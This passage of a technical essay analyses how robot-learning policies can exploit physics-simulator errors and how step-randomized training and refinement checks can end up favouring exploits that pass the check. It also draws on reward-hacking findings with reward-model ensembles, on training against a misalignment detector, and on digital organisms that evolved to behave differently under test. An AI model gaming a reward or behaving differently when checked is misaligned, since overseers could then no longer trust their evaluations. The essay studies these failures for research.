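| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

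Raising the main iteration count from 10 to 32 left the share of thrown cans almost unchanged and nearly doubled their speed. The solver had to remove the overlap within the step, whether or not that was reasonable, and extra iterations do not change that requirement.

Replays of real episodes gave similar results. In the can task, a cap of 1 m/s turned 18 of 21 failures with an ejection into successes, compared with 12 for more iterations. Even with more iterations, the engine still threw the can, at a median peak speed of 11.2 m/s.

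### Why smaller steps can throw objects faster

To remove an overlap δ within one step, the engine has to give the object a separation speed of

v = δ / h

For the median overlap of 21.5 mm and RoboTwin's 4 ms step, this is 5.4 m/s. Zhou and colleagues measured a median velocity change of 4.4 m/s. If the overlap stays the same and the step shrinks, the speed grows in proportion to 1/h, and the height the object could reach grows with 1/h²:

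| Time step | Speed without a cap | Height reached | Speed with a 1 m/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 5.4 m/s | 1.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 ms | 10.8 m/s | 5.9 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 ms | 21.5 m/s | 24 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 ms | 43 m/s | 94 m | 1 m/s |

NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* describes the effect under the heading "Overlapping objects explode". It warns that drastically cutting the time step of a running simulation can cause the same problem, and recommends capping the separation speed. ODE has a similar cap, but sets no limit by default. ODE removes only a fraction, ERP, of an overlap δ in each step, so a hard contact separates at about ERP·δ/h. This speed is lower than δ/h, but it also doubles when h is halved.

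Without a cap, the speed has no finite limit as h goes to zero, so the return of a policy that depends on it may not converge. If a policy is rewarded for how far a can flies and has learned to press it against the thin wall, its return would rise as the step shrinks, and a tester who only looks for a falling return would miss the fault. With a cap of 1 m/s, the engine removes the overlap over 21.5 ms at every step size in the table. The throw is much weaker but no longer depends on the time step, so the behaviour would pass the check.

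These calculations assume a fixed overlap. Zhou and colleagues ran the RoboTwin episodes and the stress test only at a 4 ms time step. At another step size, the can would pass through slightly different positions, and a particular false contact might appear earlier, later or not at all.

### Results with the smaller threshold

Zhou and colleagues then changed this one constant in a copy of RoboTwin's engine. The changed threshold also affects ordinary contacts during the grasp, so replays soon drift away from their recordings. They therefore let the policies run afresh, with 20 episodes on each of the five container tasks:

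| Model | Successes, original | Successes, smaller threshold | Episodes with an ejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 12, then 0 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 10, then 1 |

In another 200 episodes with each engine, HyVLA's successes rose from 179 to 196, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 30 to zero. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes hardly changed, going from 721 out of 780 to 719. The smaller threshold therefore removed the fault without making unrelated tasks easier.

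The change also raised the rank correlation between simulated and real success across five models from 0.40 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the episode counts, because each model had only 30 trials on the real robot and the best four were within four successes of one another.

Capping the separation speed for whole episodes was a poor substitute. It raised LingBot-VA's success in the can task from 67 to 81 of 90 episodes, but lowered it from 18 to 10 of 20 in a task that involves placing various objects in a basket.

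### Errors that policies had not learned to exploit

The ejections mostly hurt the policies. There is no sign that either model had learned to trigger them, and they also hurt the scripted controller, which does not learn. In a few episodes they helped by luck, since a can that flies up may land back in the basket. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA had 19 successes that contained an ejection, and 10 of them became failures when Zhou and colleagues slowed the separation. The study therefore shows that a simulator error can survive more accurate solving, but not that training selected for it.

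The smaller threshold does not prevent every false contact. RoboDojo, another benchmark, runs PhysX on GPUs, which use different collision code. Zhou and colleagues examined two ejections there in which a test tube flew off a rack after the engine detected a false overlap. The overlap disappeared when they simulated the same moment on a CPU, or when they built the rack from convex pieces. They have not found the cause.

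MuJoCo produced fewer and slower ejections, with a top speed of 1.6 m/s in 700 episodes. In one of them, it reported that a mug penetrated part of a microwave by 243 mm, while its distance function gave 1.4 mm.

An overlap can also come from the scene file. In LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or a table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects come to rest before the policy acts, and the tested policy succeeded about as often from these states (96.2 per cent) as from the others (94.8 per cent). Reducing the time step would leave the initial overlap unchanged, because it is stored in the file.

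## Why training on varied step sizes can favour exploits that pass the check

A simulator error becomes an exploit only if some policy can use it to increase its return and training finds that policy. The time step affects which policies can do this, so someone worried about exploits that work only at 2 ms can vary the step during training. Step-randomized training changes the step size between or within episodes and maximizes the average return.

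When training varies the step size, a trick that depends on one step size fails in most episodes. An exploit that works at every step size, and so passes a refinement check, earns as much as before. Once the competing trick is gone, this exploit may earn more than any other behaviour.

### Three parts of a simulated return

The return of a policy π at time step h has three parts:

J_h(π) = J_real(π) + M(π) + D_h(π)

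J_real is the return on the real robot, as before. The model gain M = J_0 − J_real is the error of the limit model, and the step gain D_h = J_h − J_0 is the discretization error. Either gain can be negative. If training uses step size h in a share w_h of the episodes, the optimizer maximizes

J_mix(π) = J_real(π) + M(π) + Σ w_h·D_h(π)

Averaging shrinks the last term for a policy that gains at only a few step sizes. It leaves M unchanged because the shares add up to one. Two policies whose returns do not depend on h therefore keep the same ranking whatever step sizes the designers choose.

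The idea of randomizing whatever a simulator gets wrong goes back to evolutionary robotics. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed varying every unrealistic aspect of a simulation from trial to trial, so that a controller could score reliably only by ignoring it. In one test, a small wheeled robot had to navigate a T-shaped maze. The simulation contained only straight corridors and moved the robot from one to another at the junction, which put a wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. The sensors facing that wall returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others. Controllers that scored reliably across these trials also worked on the real robot.

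The method requires that the different versions of an unrealistic aspect have nothing in common. Step-randomized training varies the step size but keeps the same contact law, friction limits and material parameters in every episode. Jakobi considered identifying the unrealistic aspects the hardest part of the method.

### Three policies at four time steps

Suppose a policy that does its task without relying on a simulator error earns 100 both in simulation and in reality. Policy A earns 40 in reality but exploits an error that is largest at a 2 ms time step. Policy B earns 50 in reality and gains another 80 in simulation from an error in the contact law.

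| Policy | True return | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 4 ms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 40 | 40 | 50 | 160 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

Training at 2 ms selects A, which the tester would reject after a refinement check because its return drops from 160 to 50 and then to 40. Training on an equal mixture of the four step sizes selects B, which passes the check because it earns 130 in every run, but earns only 50 on the robot. Randomizing the step size therefore yields a policy that is slightly better than A but whose poor performance the check doesn't detect.

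The result depends on the size of B's gain. If the contact error is worth 40 instead of 80, B earns 90 at every step size and the mixture selects the honest policy. Training at 2 ms would still have selected A, so here randomization solves the problem. The dividing line is a gain of 50, the amount by which B's true return falls short of the honest policy's:

M(B) > J_real(honest) − J_real(B)

This condition does not include the step sizes. If the simulator is also wrong about the honest policy, M(B) − M(honest) replaces M(B). A simulator that makes the honest task harder than it really is therefore makes cheating more attractive.

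The mixture also has to be reasonably even. If more than about 72 per cent of episodes run at 2 ms and the rest are split among the other three steps, training favours A again.

### Varying the source of the error

B would lose its advantage if training varied the contact law. If half of the episodes ran in a second engine without the error B exploits, B would average 50 + 40 = 90, which is less than the honest policy's average.

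In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a humanoid robot in three simulators at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis). They argue that randomizing the parameters of a single simulator does not change its contact solver, integrator or modelling choices. In MuJoCo, which they did not use for training, the controllers' success was 52.8 per cent higher than that of controllers trained only in IsaacSim.

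The theorem that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than any single member assumes that the simulators err in different directions, so that a suitable average partly cancels their errors. Errors that all the simulators share do not average out. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX, so if the three simulators had equal shares of the episodes, a PhysX error would affect two thirds of them. B would then average about 103 and beat the honest policy after all.

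The theory of domain randomization, which is training across many varied simulators, makes a similar assumption. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat it as maximizing the average return over a set of simulators, and assume that one of them behaves exactly like the real environment. They prove that, under some further conditions, the resulting policy's shortfall against the best possible policy for the real environment grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions in an episode, or more slowly. The worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to that number.

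Varying only h does not satisfy this assumption if every version of the simulator has the wrong friction. In the sliding-block example, the simulated friction coefficient was 0.3 and the real one 0.5. Changing the time step does not change the coefficient, but drawing it uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6 includes values near the real one. A launch at 2 m/s then carries the block past the 60 cm line in only about 35 per cent of episodes, so training can favour a faster launch.

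### Selection on what remains

The three-policy example has a clear winner by construction. With many candidates, one can ask how strongly selection favours each part of the return. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a closely related problem, in which several AI judges score written answers and a program picks the answer with the highest average score. In one version, each score is the answer's quality plus an error c that all judges share and an error u that belongs to one judge. With J judges,

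variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

With time steps in place of judges, the shared error is the model gain, and a refinement check measures the disagreement between step sizes. Adding step sizes reduces the part of the average error that comes from disagreement, but it doesn't reduce the model gain. Because all the step sizes share the model gain, it doesn't contribute to the disagreement that the check measures.

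Afrin and Shihab also prove that shared error cannot be separated from quality using the scores alone, because adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same. In the same way, policy B is indistinguishable in simulation from a policy with a true return of 130 and no model gain.

For a numerical example, suppose training amounts to picking the best of 1,000 candidates. Their true returns vary with a standard deviation of 20, their model gains also with 20, and their step gains with 40 at each step size. All these quantities are independent and normally distributed. On average, the winner exceeds a typical candidate by these amounts:

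| Step sizes in training | True return | Model gain | Average step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 106 |
| 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| very many | 46 | 46 | 0 |

Randomizing the step size during training finds policies that perform better in reality, which is a good reason to do it. But it also selects more strongly for model gain, because random differences in step gain no longer hide differences in real performance and model gain. Randomization shrinks only step gain, which is the part a refinement check can detect.

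In practice, gains at different step sizes are not independent, since an exploit that works at 1 ms often works at 2 ms too. Four step sizes therefore count as fewer than four independent ones. Similarly, in one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four AI judges counted as only about 1.5 independent judges.

Language-model research provides direct evidence of this pattern. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging over several reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not end it, because some errors were common to all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on school mathematics problems with a group of evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the group's average score kept rising, apparently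 because the model had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

### What a pass is worth

A tester's trust in a pass should depend on which kinds of policy training usually produces. Suppose 100 training runs at a single step size yield 50 policies that use no exploit, 30 that use step-dependent exploits and 20 that use step-independent ones. A perfect refinement check rejects the 30 with step-dependent exploits and passes the other 70, of which 50, or about 71 per cent, use no exploit.

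Now suppose the designers randomize the step. The 50 honest policies and the 20 step-independent exploits stay as they are, since their returns do not depend on h. The other 30 runs have to end somewhere else:

| Training | Honest policies that pass | Exploits that pass | Honest share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Randomized, all 30 become honest | 80 | 20 | 80% |
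| Randomized, all 30 become step-independent exploits | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the last row every policy passes, so the check provides no information. The honest share stays at the 50 per cent a tester would have expected before running it.

To find the break-even point, let H, D and I be the numbers of honest policies, step-dependent exploits and step-independent exploits at a single step size. Let s be the share of the D runs that randomization makes honest, while the rest become step-independent exploits. Randomization leaves the value of a pass unchanged if

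(H + s·D) / (H + D + I) = H / (H + I)

Cross-multiplying and cancelling H·(H + I) from both sides leaves s·D·(H + I) = H·D, and so

s = H / (H + I)

The break-even share equals the original value of a pass, here 5/7 or 71 per cent, so at least 22 of the 30 runs have to become honest for a pass to be worth more than before. This is because adding 30 new policies to the 70 that already passed raises the honest share only if the new ones are honest more often than the 70. D cancels out, so the break-even share doesn't depend on how common step-dependent exploits were.

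In this model, randomization does not reduce the number of honest policies, and usually increases it. But a team that needs one policy for a robot can discard a failed policy and train again, so the share of passing policies that are honest matters more to it than the number. With a single step size, the team needs about 1.4 runs (100/70) per pass, and the policy it ends up with is honest 71 per cent of the time. Randomization saves the extra runs, but below the break-even share it makes the final policy less likely to be honest.

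A weaker check strengthens the case for randomization. If the check misses 10 per cent of step-dependent exploits, 68 per cent of the solutions that pass after training at a single step size are honest (50 out of 73), and the break-even share falls to 62 per cent. Without any check, randomization cannot lower the honest share in this model.

An AI Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the same distinction about tests for whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. In its example, 10 per cent of training ideas produce a system with the intended goals, and the test judges 90 per cent of systems correctly. Developers who discard systems that fail and try another idea at random get a good system half of the time. If they instead train the system to pass the test, and a bad system can easily learn to pass, their chance of getting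 a good one probably stays near the original 10 per cent.

Step-randomized training is a milder case of training on the test, since it rewards policies for doing well at the step sizes that the check will use. It is milder because the 30 runs produce exploits only where a step-independent exploit gets more reward than doing the task as intended. In the three-policy example, s is 1 if B's gain is below 50 and 0 if it is above. No one appears to have measured s for a real set of robot tasks.

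### Whether training finds step-independent exploits

For training to select an exploit, the model error must be large enough to increase the reward, and training must be able to reach the behaviour that uses it. Reinforcement learning mostly proceeds by small improvements. For example, the 2 N motor shakes a body off a springy floor by reversing its push every 30 ms. If the reward is the height of the body, each well-timed push raises the return a little, so training can learn the behaviour gradually. If the only reward is for leaving the floor, random pushes have to hit the right rhythm several times in a row before the policy gets any reward.

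*Physical AI* lists four settings that determine which artifacts an optimizer can find: the time step, the collision geometry, the solver tolerance and the softness of the contacts. Step-randomized training varies the time step and usually keeps the other three fixed.

The strongest evidence that model errors can both increase a policy's reward and be easy to reach comes from learned simulators, in which a neural network trained on recordings predicts the robot's motion. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes rebuilding such simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators predicted unseen recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained in single-network simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in physics simulation.

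The failed policies had moved far outside the recorded data, with simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of the original researchers' policy. A finer time step would not have helped, because the network's training data contained no falls. But not every faulty simulator produced an exploit. One policy stood still, and another fell in every episode, as its simulator had predicted.

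Learned simulators can be wrong in more ways than a physics engine, so these numbers probably overstate the risk for engines. The evidence from engines is mixed. Schwarke and colleagues' robot learned to exploit a springy floor, but not a contact model that applied force too early. The policies Zhou and colleagues tested had not learned to use the engine's false contacts.

Randomization can itself introduce an error to exploit. Jakobi recounts earlier experiments in which the simulated robot's sensors and motors were noisier than the real ones. Because the extra noise was present in every trial, some controllers evolved to use it, and they failed on the real robot. Jakobi advised changing the noise level between trials.

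### What the theorem on imperfect models proves

A recent theorem addresses whether a simulator can be imperfect without being exploitable at all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of an environment as exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. Optimizing in the simulator can then mean choosing the policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that such a pair of policies exists under these conditions:

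1. The environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and at least two but finitely many actions. Rewards are the same in both models, and later rewards count less than earlier ones.
2. The set of possible policies contains an open set. This means it includes some policy that gives every action a non-zero probability in every state, together with all policies close enough to it.
3. Neither model gives every policy the same return.
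4. The two models do not rank all policies identically.

A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them, and the proof relies on this smoothness. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the two models at any policy, some small change to that policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. The policies before and after that change form the misranked pair. If the direction is the same everywhere, the ranking of policies is the same in both models, which the fourth condition excludes.

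The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

Varying the time step does not avoid this problem either. If the simulator draws a new step size independently at every decision, the mixture is a single model of the environment, and the theorem applies to it directly. If the step size changes only between episodes, training maximizes an average over several models. The theorem as stated does not cover this case, but the argument about small changes still works wherever the direction that improves the average differs from the direction that improves real performance.

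Robots do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Their positions and motor commands are continuous, and the paper leaves continuous environments to future work. A neural network with fewer adjustable weights than the environment has states cannot cover an open set of policies. The theorem also does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as the three in the table. With a gain of 40 for B, those policies score 100, 90 and 80 under the mixture and 100, 50 and 40 in reality, so their order is the same.

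The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists. It does not show that training will find the pair or that the difference in return is large. For the size of the difference, the paper gives a separate bound. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states, and let each decision earn between 0 and 1. The models cannot disagree by more than ε in both directions if the effective horizon, roughly the number of decisions that matter, is at most

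H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives 11 decisions, or 0.22 seconds for a policy that acts every 20 ms. At a horizon of 100 decisions, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the two models' returns could differ by up to about 50 in either direction, out of a maximum of 100.

The bound is even weaker for an ordinary physics engine. If the engine always predicts one exact next state and the real robot ends up in a slightly different one, δ is 1, however small the difference. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then two decisions. The bound therefore cannot rule out large exploits, though this doesn't mean they are likely.

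### Step sizes outside the training range

Training on a mixture of step sizes selects policies that do well at those step sizes. A check at the same step sizes reruns the policy under conditions it was trained on, so even a policy that exploits discretization error can pass.

Suppose a policy fires a small object at 10 m/s at a plate 1 mm thick and earns a reward if the object gets through. The engine notices the plate only if it finds the object inside it at the end of a step. The chance of passing through is therefore 1 minus the plate's thickness divided by the distance covered in one step:

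| Time step | Distance per step | Chance of passing through | In the training mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 40 mm | 97.5% | yes |
| 2 ms | 20 mm | 95% | yes |
| 1 ms | 10 mm | 90% | yes |
| 0.5 ms | 5 mm | 80% | yes |
| 0.25 ms | 2.5 mm | 60% | no |
| 0.125 ms | 1.25 mm | 20% | no |
| 0.1 ms | 1 mm | 0% | no |

The trick works in 91 per cent of training episodes, so randomizing the step size hardly penalizes it. Its success rate collapses below 0.5 ms, but is only five percentage points lower at 1 ms than at 2 ms, a difference that a tester could easily miss with 100 episodes per step size.

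The refinement check should therefore include step sizes well below the smallest used in training. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues more generally that developers should use some tests in training and reserve others, because what they leave out of training determines what they can still measure. Reserving the finest step sizes lets the check still detect exploits that rely on discretization error, but it does not help detect policy B, whose return is also 130 at those step sizes.

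### Repeated auditing and retraining

A team can select for step-independent exploits without randomizing the time step. If it runs a refinement check after each round of training, the effect depends on what it does with the failures.

Discarding the failed runs and starting afresh is the safest option. In the example with 100 runs, the 30 failures lead to 30 new runs, of which 15 give honest policies, 6 give step-independent exploits and 9 fail again. The honest share of passes stays at 71 per cent in every round. This assumes the new runs are independent of the old ones. A commenter on the original forum post objects that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, and the same applies to robots. If the simulator and reward make B the easiest policy to find, most new runs will find B.

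Continuing to train the failed policy with a penalty for returns that change with the step size, by contrast, discourages A but not B, just as step-randomized training does. The same break-even rule applies, so this repair makes a pass less reliable unless more than 71 per cent of the repaired policies become honest. Adjusting the reward or the training settings until a policy passes has an effect somewhere in between, because the team uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

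Filtering a dataset can also select for exploits that pass the check. If someone follows the advice in *Physical AI* and discards recorded behaviours that fail with a smaller time step, the honest share of the example dataset rises from 50 to 71 per cent, but the share of step-independent exploits also rises, from 20 to 29 per cent. A policy trained to imitate the filtered dataset is therefore trained on a higher proportion of these exploits.

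All of this can happen without the policy recognizing the check or trying to evade it. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

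Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half of the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Mutation and deletion were enough to produce this behaviour. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

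Unlike rejecting policies, correcting the simulator removes the gain itself, but it may take several attempts. Dharna and colleagues report that after Baker's team fixed a bug that let its hide-and-seek agents run away forever, the agents found box surfing. Punch's physicists gave up after their corrected energy model was exploited a second time. But once Sims had corrected the integration and collision errors, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

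## Training with randomized time steps in practice

Researchers who have varied simulated time have mostly done so because a real robot doesn't act at perfectly regular intervals. The argument that step-randomized training can favour step-independent exploits assumes a different motive, which is to discourage exploits that depend on the step.

### Varying the time between actions

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a target on a table, randomizing 95 parameters. Most, such as masses, stayed fixed for an episode, but the time between actions changed at every action. They describe this as a simple model of the real controller's latency.

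When they fixed this interval and kept randomizing everything else, success on the real arm fell from 89 to 29 per cent. However, the interval between actions is separate from the physics step h. A longer interval makes the robot react later whatever the value of h, so the result is only weak evidence about discretization error.

### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, did vary h. At OpenAI, they trained a policy in MuJoCo for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, to turn a block to one target orientation after another. The policy chose an action every 80 ms, which the simulator normally covered in ten steps of 8 ms. During training, they lengthened the steps:

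h = 8 ms + x

The extra time x came from an exponential distribution with a rate between 1,250 and 10,000 per second, redrawn for each episode. Its mean, one divided by the rate, was therefore between 0.1 and 0.8 ms. Averaged over all episodes, the extra time was about 0.24 ms, or 3 per cent of the step, and fewer than 1 step in 200 exceeded 10 ms.

The paper gives no separate reason for this setting. It describes the setting right after a model of delayed actions, which it justifies by the delays between sensing and acting on the real hand.

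Each action lasted ten physics steps, so longer steps also delayed the next action, raising the average time between actions to between 81 and 88 ms. The setting therefore varied the robot's reaction time along with the discretization error.

The range was also too narrow to discourage many exploits. For example, a policy might push an object at 1 m/s through a wall 2 mm thick, which works if no step ends with the object inside the wall. The chance of this is 75 per cent with 8 ms steps and 77 per cent with 8.8 ms steps, so the randomization would hardly affect the exploit. With 2 ms steps, it never works. Every training step lasted at least 8 ms, so a refinement check with shorter steps still tests the policy outside the training range and can expose the exploit.

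### The Rubik's cube system

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used an improved version of the same setup. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to turn the cube's faces and flip the cube. Their time step was

h = e^(0.6a)·(h₀ + x·e^b)

where h₀ is the normal step and x is a random extra like the one from 2018. The parameter a stretches or shrinks the whole step, and b changes the size of the extra.

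By the end of training, an action lasted between 50 and 150 ms in the block task and between 50 and 130 ms in the cube task. With ten physics steps per action, as in 2018, the physics step h would range from 5 to 15 ms in the block task and from 5 to 13 ms in the cube task. The wall trick would work 60 per cent of the time at 5 ms and 87 per cent at 15 ms. A refinement check that compared 10 ms with 5 ms would stay within the training range, so a tester would have to use steps shorter than 5 ms.

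People did not choose these ranges. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Each parameter starts at a single value, calibrated on the real robot.
2. In about half of the runs, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the others at random from their ranges.
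3. It counts how many targets the policy reaches in that run.
4. After 240 runs at the same end, it averages the counts. If the average is at least 20, it moves that end outwards by a small amount. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inwards.

This procedure could preserve an exploit that depends on the step size. If the exploit stops working at fine steps, the policy succeeds less often at the lower end of the range, and the program moves that end back up. Training then contains few episodes in which the exploit fails. The policy also learns from the runs at the ends, so it may still find a better behaviour before the range narrows. An exploit that does not depend on the step size keeps the success count high at both ends and lets the range widen. Akkaya and colleagues do not report either case.

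The cube policy also trained with varied contact softness. ADR changed MuJoCo's time constant, damping ratio and impedance, as well as the distances at which contacts begin to act. Unlike varying the time step, this changes the limit model. An exploit that needs one particular stiffness would fail in many episodes. But the list of randomized settings does not include solver iterations, solver tolerance or an alternative friction law. Randomizing the time constant and impedance also changes the size of MuJoCo's creep under load but never removes it.

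Long steps may have softened the contacts further. If the contacts used MuJoCo's default time constant of 20 ms and its safeguard was on, a 15 ms step would raise the time constant to 30 ms, and resting bodies would sink 2.25 times as deep. In that case, randomizing the time step would also have randomized the contact stiffness.

### Results on the real hand

Both teams counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached, up to 50, in ten trials per policy:

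| Task and training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Block, 2018: all randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| Block, 2018: no observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Block, 2018: no physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 |
| Block, 2018: no unmodelled effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| Block, 2018: no randomization | 1.1 | 0 |
| Block, 2019: ranges set by hand | 2.7 | 1 |
| Block, 2019: ADR, same training time | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Block, 2019: ADR, longest training | 32.0 | 42 |
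| Cube, 2019: ranges set by hand | 1.8 | 2 |
| Cube, 2019: ADR, same training time | 3.8 | 3 |
| Cube, 2019: ADR, longest training | 26.8 | 22 |

The "unmodelled effects" include slack in the tendons, delayed actions and lost tracking markers. In the cube task, the best policy did the equivalent of solving a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials.

Randomization as a whole clearly helped, but how much randomizing the time step contributed is unknown. Andrychowicz and colleagues never removed it alone, and their description of the randomization groups does not mention it. The hand-set ranges were the same in 2019 as in 2018, so the comparison with ADR changes many ranges at once. Comparisons between the years are also unreliable, because the 2018 policy's mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it on their altered hardware.

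These trials do not count exploits either. In 2018, the best-known policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the physical hand. Exploits could explain some of that gap, but so could the simulator's rigid contact models, its lack of tendons, or the condition of the hand.

### Later work with a fixed step

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire et al., 2022) applied ADR to a cheaper four-fingered hand but kept the simulation step at 1/60 of a second. It varied timing through delayed actions and a changing camera refresh rate. The best policy averaged 27.8 successes in one set of ten trials, without the cap of 50. Because the hand and simulator were different, this result doesn't measure the value of randomizing the time step, but it shows that a policy for such a task can transfer without it.

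They also noticed that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. They suspect a "null space" of policies that score alike in simulation but perform differently in reality. Either exploits shared by all the randomized simulations or differences in behaviour that don't matter in simulation would produce this pattern.

Randomizing the time step can be impractical. Handa and colleagues simulated thousands of hands in parallel, but their simulator could not give each one its own gravity, so they had to change gravity for all of them at once. A similar limit probably applies to step sizes. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, lists numerical solvers and contact models among the typical sources of deviation, but warns that redrawing physical parameters at every time step makes training much noisier and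 typically requires recreating the simulation each time.

We found no training run from 2025 or 2026 that varies the time step, the number of substeps, the solver iterations or the solver tolerance, although such settings can easily go unreported. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a current training framework that supports a form of automatic domain randomization (ADR). The physics settings it names for randomization include friction, mass, gravity and contact offsets. Of these, contact offsets are the closest to solver settings.

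Recent projects mostly randomize properties of the robot and its surroundings. *MorFiC* (2026) trains four-legged robots at a fixed 5 ms step with random friction and action lag. *TaskNPoint* (2026) trains a humanoid to hit a backhand, also with 5 ms steps, and varies foot friction, pushes, the centre of mass and sensor bias. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) adds action delays of up to two steps and varied bounciness. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) lists variations in friction, mass and centre of mass, along with random forces.

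*Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) comes closer to varying h. Its training program draws a random delay for each episode and uses it to split every simulation interval, whose total length is fixed, into two parts. The program reads the robot's state at the split to compute the next motor command, but keeps applying the current command until the interval ends. If the engine simulates each part in a single step, h varies as a side effect.

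Some researchers expect randomization to prevent exploits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives this as a reason for varying friction, terrain, masses and joint properties. This can hinder exploits that depend on particular values of these quantities, but it does not correct errors in the contact law.

### How a policy could infer the step size

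Both OpenAI teams used recurrent policies, whose memory carries information from one decision to the next. The step size is not an input to these policies, but they could infer it from the motion they observe.

If an action always lasts ten physics steps, the time step is easy to infer. Under semi-implicit Euler with time step h, an object that falls from rest for n steps drops by g·h²·n(n + 1)/2. During one action, it therefore falls 13 mm with a 5 ms step and 54 mm with a 10 ms step.

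If the designers fix the duration T of an action and vary only h, the clue is much fainter. The drop is then

g·T·(T + h)/2

For T = 80 ms, the object falls 34.5 mm at h = 8 ms, 33.0 mm at h = 4 ms and 31.4 mm in the limit as h goes to 0. To tell the two step sizes apart, a policy would have to detect a difference of 1.6 mm. Andrychowicz and colleagues added random noise of 1 mm to each reading of the object's position, so a policy might need to observe several falls or other motions to be confident.

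A policy that knows its step size can use a different exploit at each one. Suppose each of four step sizes has its own exploit, which earns 160 at that step size, 50 at the other three and 40 in reality, while doing the task as intended earns 100 everywhere. A policy without memory that commits to one exploit averages 77.5 across the four step sizes, so training favors doing the task as intended. A policy with memory could do the task as intended for the first tenth of an episode, identify the step size and then use the matching exploit. It would earn about 154 at every step size, but only 46 in reality.

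This also beats policy B from the earlier example, which earned 130 through an error in the contact law. Memory would undo the averaging that makes step-randomized training work, and the policy would pass a refinement check at the training steps, though it would still fail at much finer steps, where no trick works. A tester could also change h halfway through an episode while keeping the duration of each action fixed. The policy would use the wrong trick until its memory reflected the new step, and its reward would dip.

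A real robot has no physics step, so the policy would act as it did in simulation at whichever step best fits the motion it observes. In OpenAI's design, a hand that acts every 80 ms resembles the simulation with an 8 ms step. The policy would probably use whatever it had learned at that step, including any exploit.

### Evidence that policies identify their simulator

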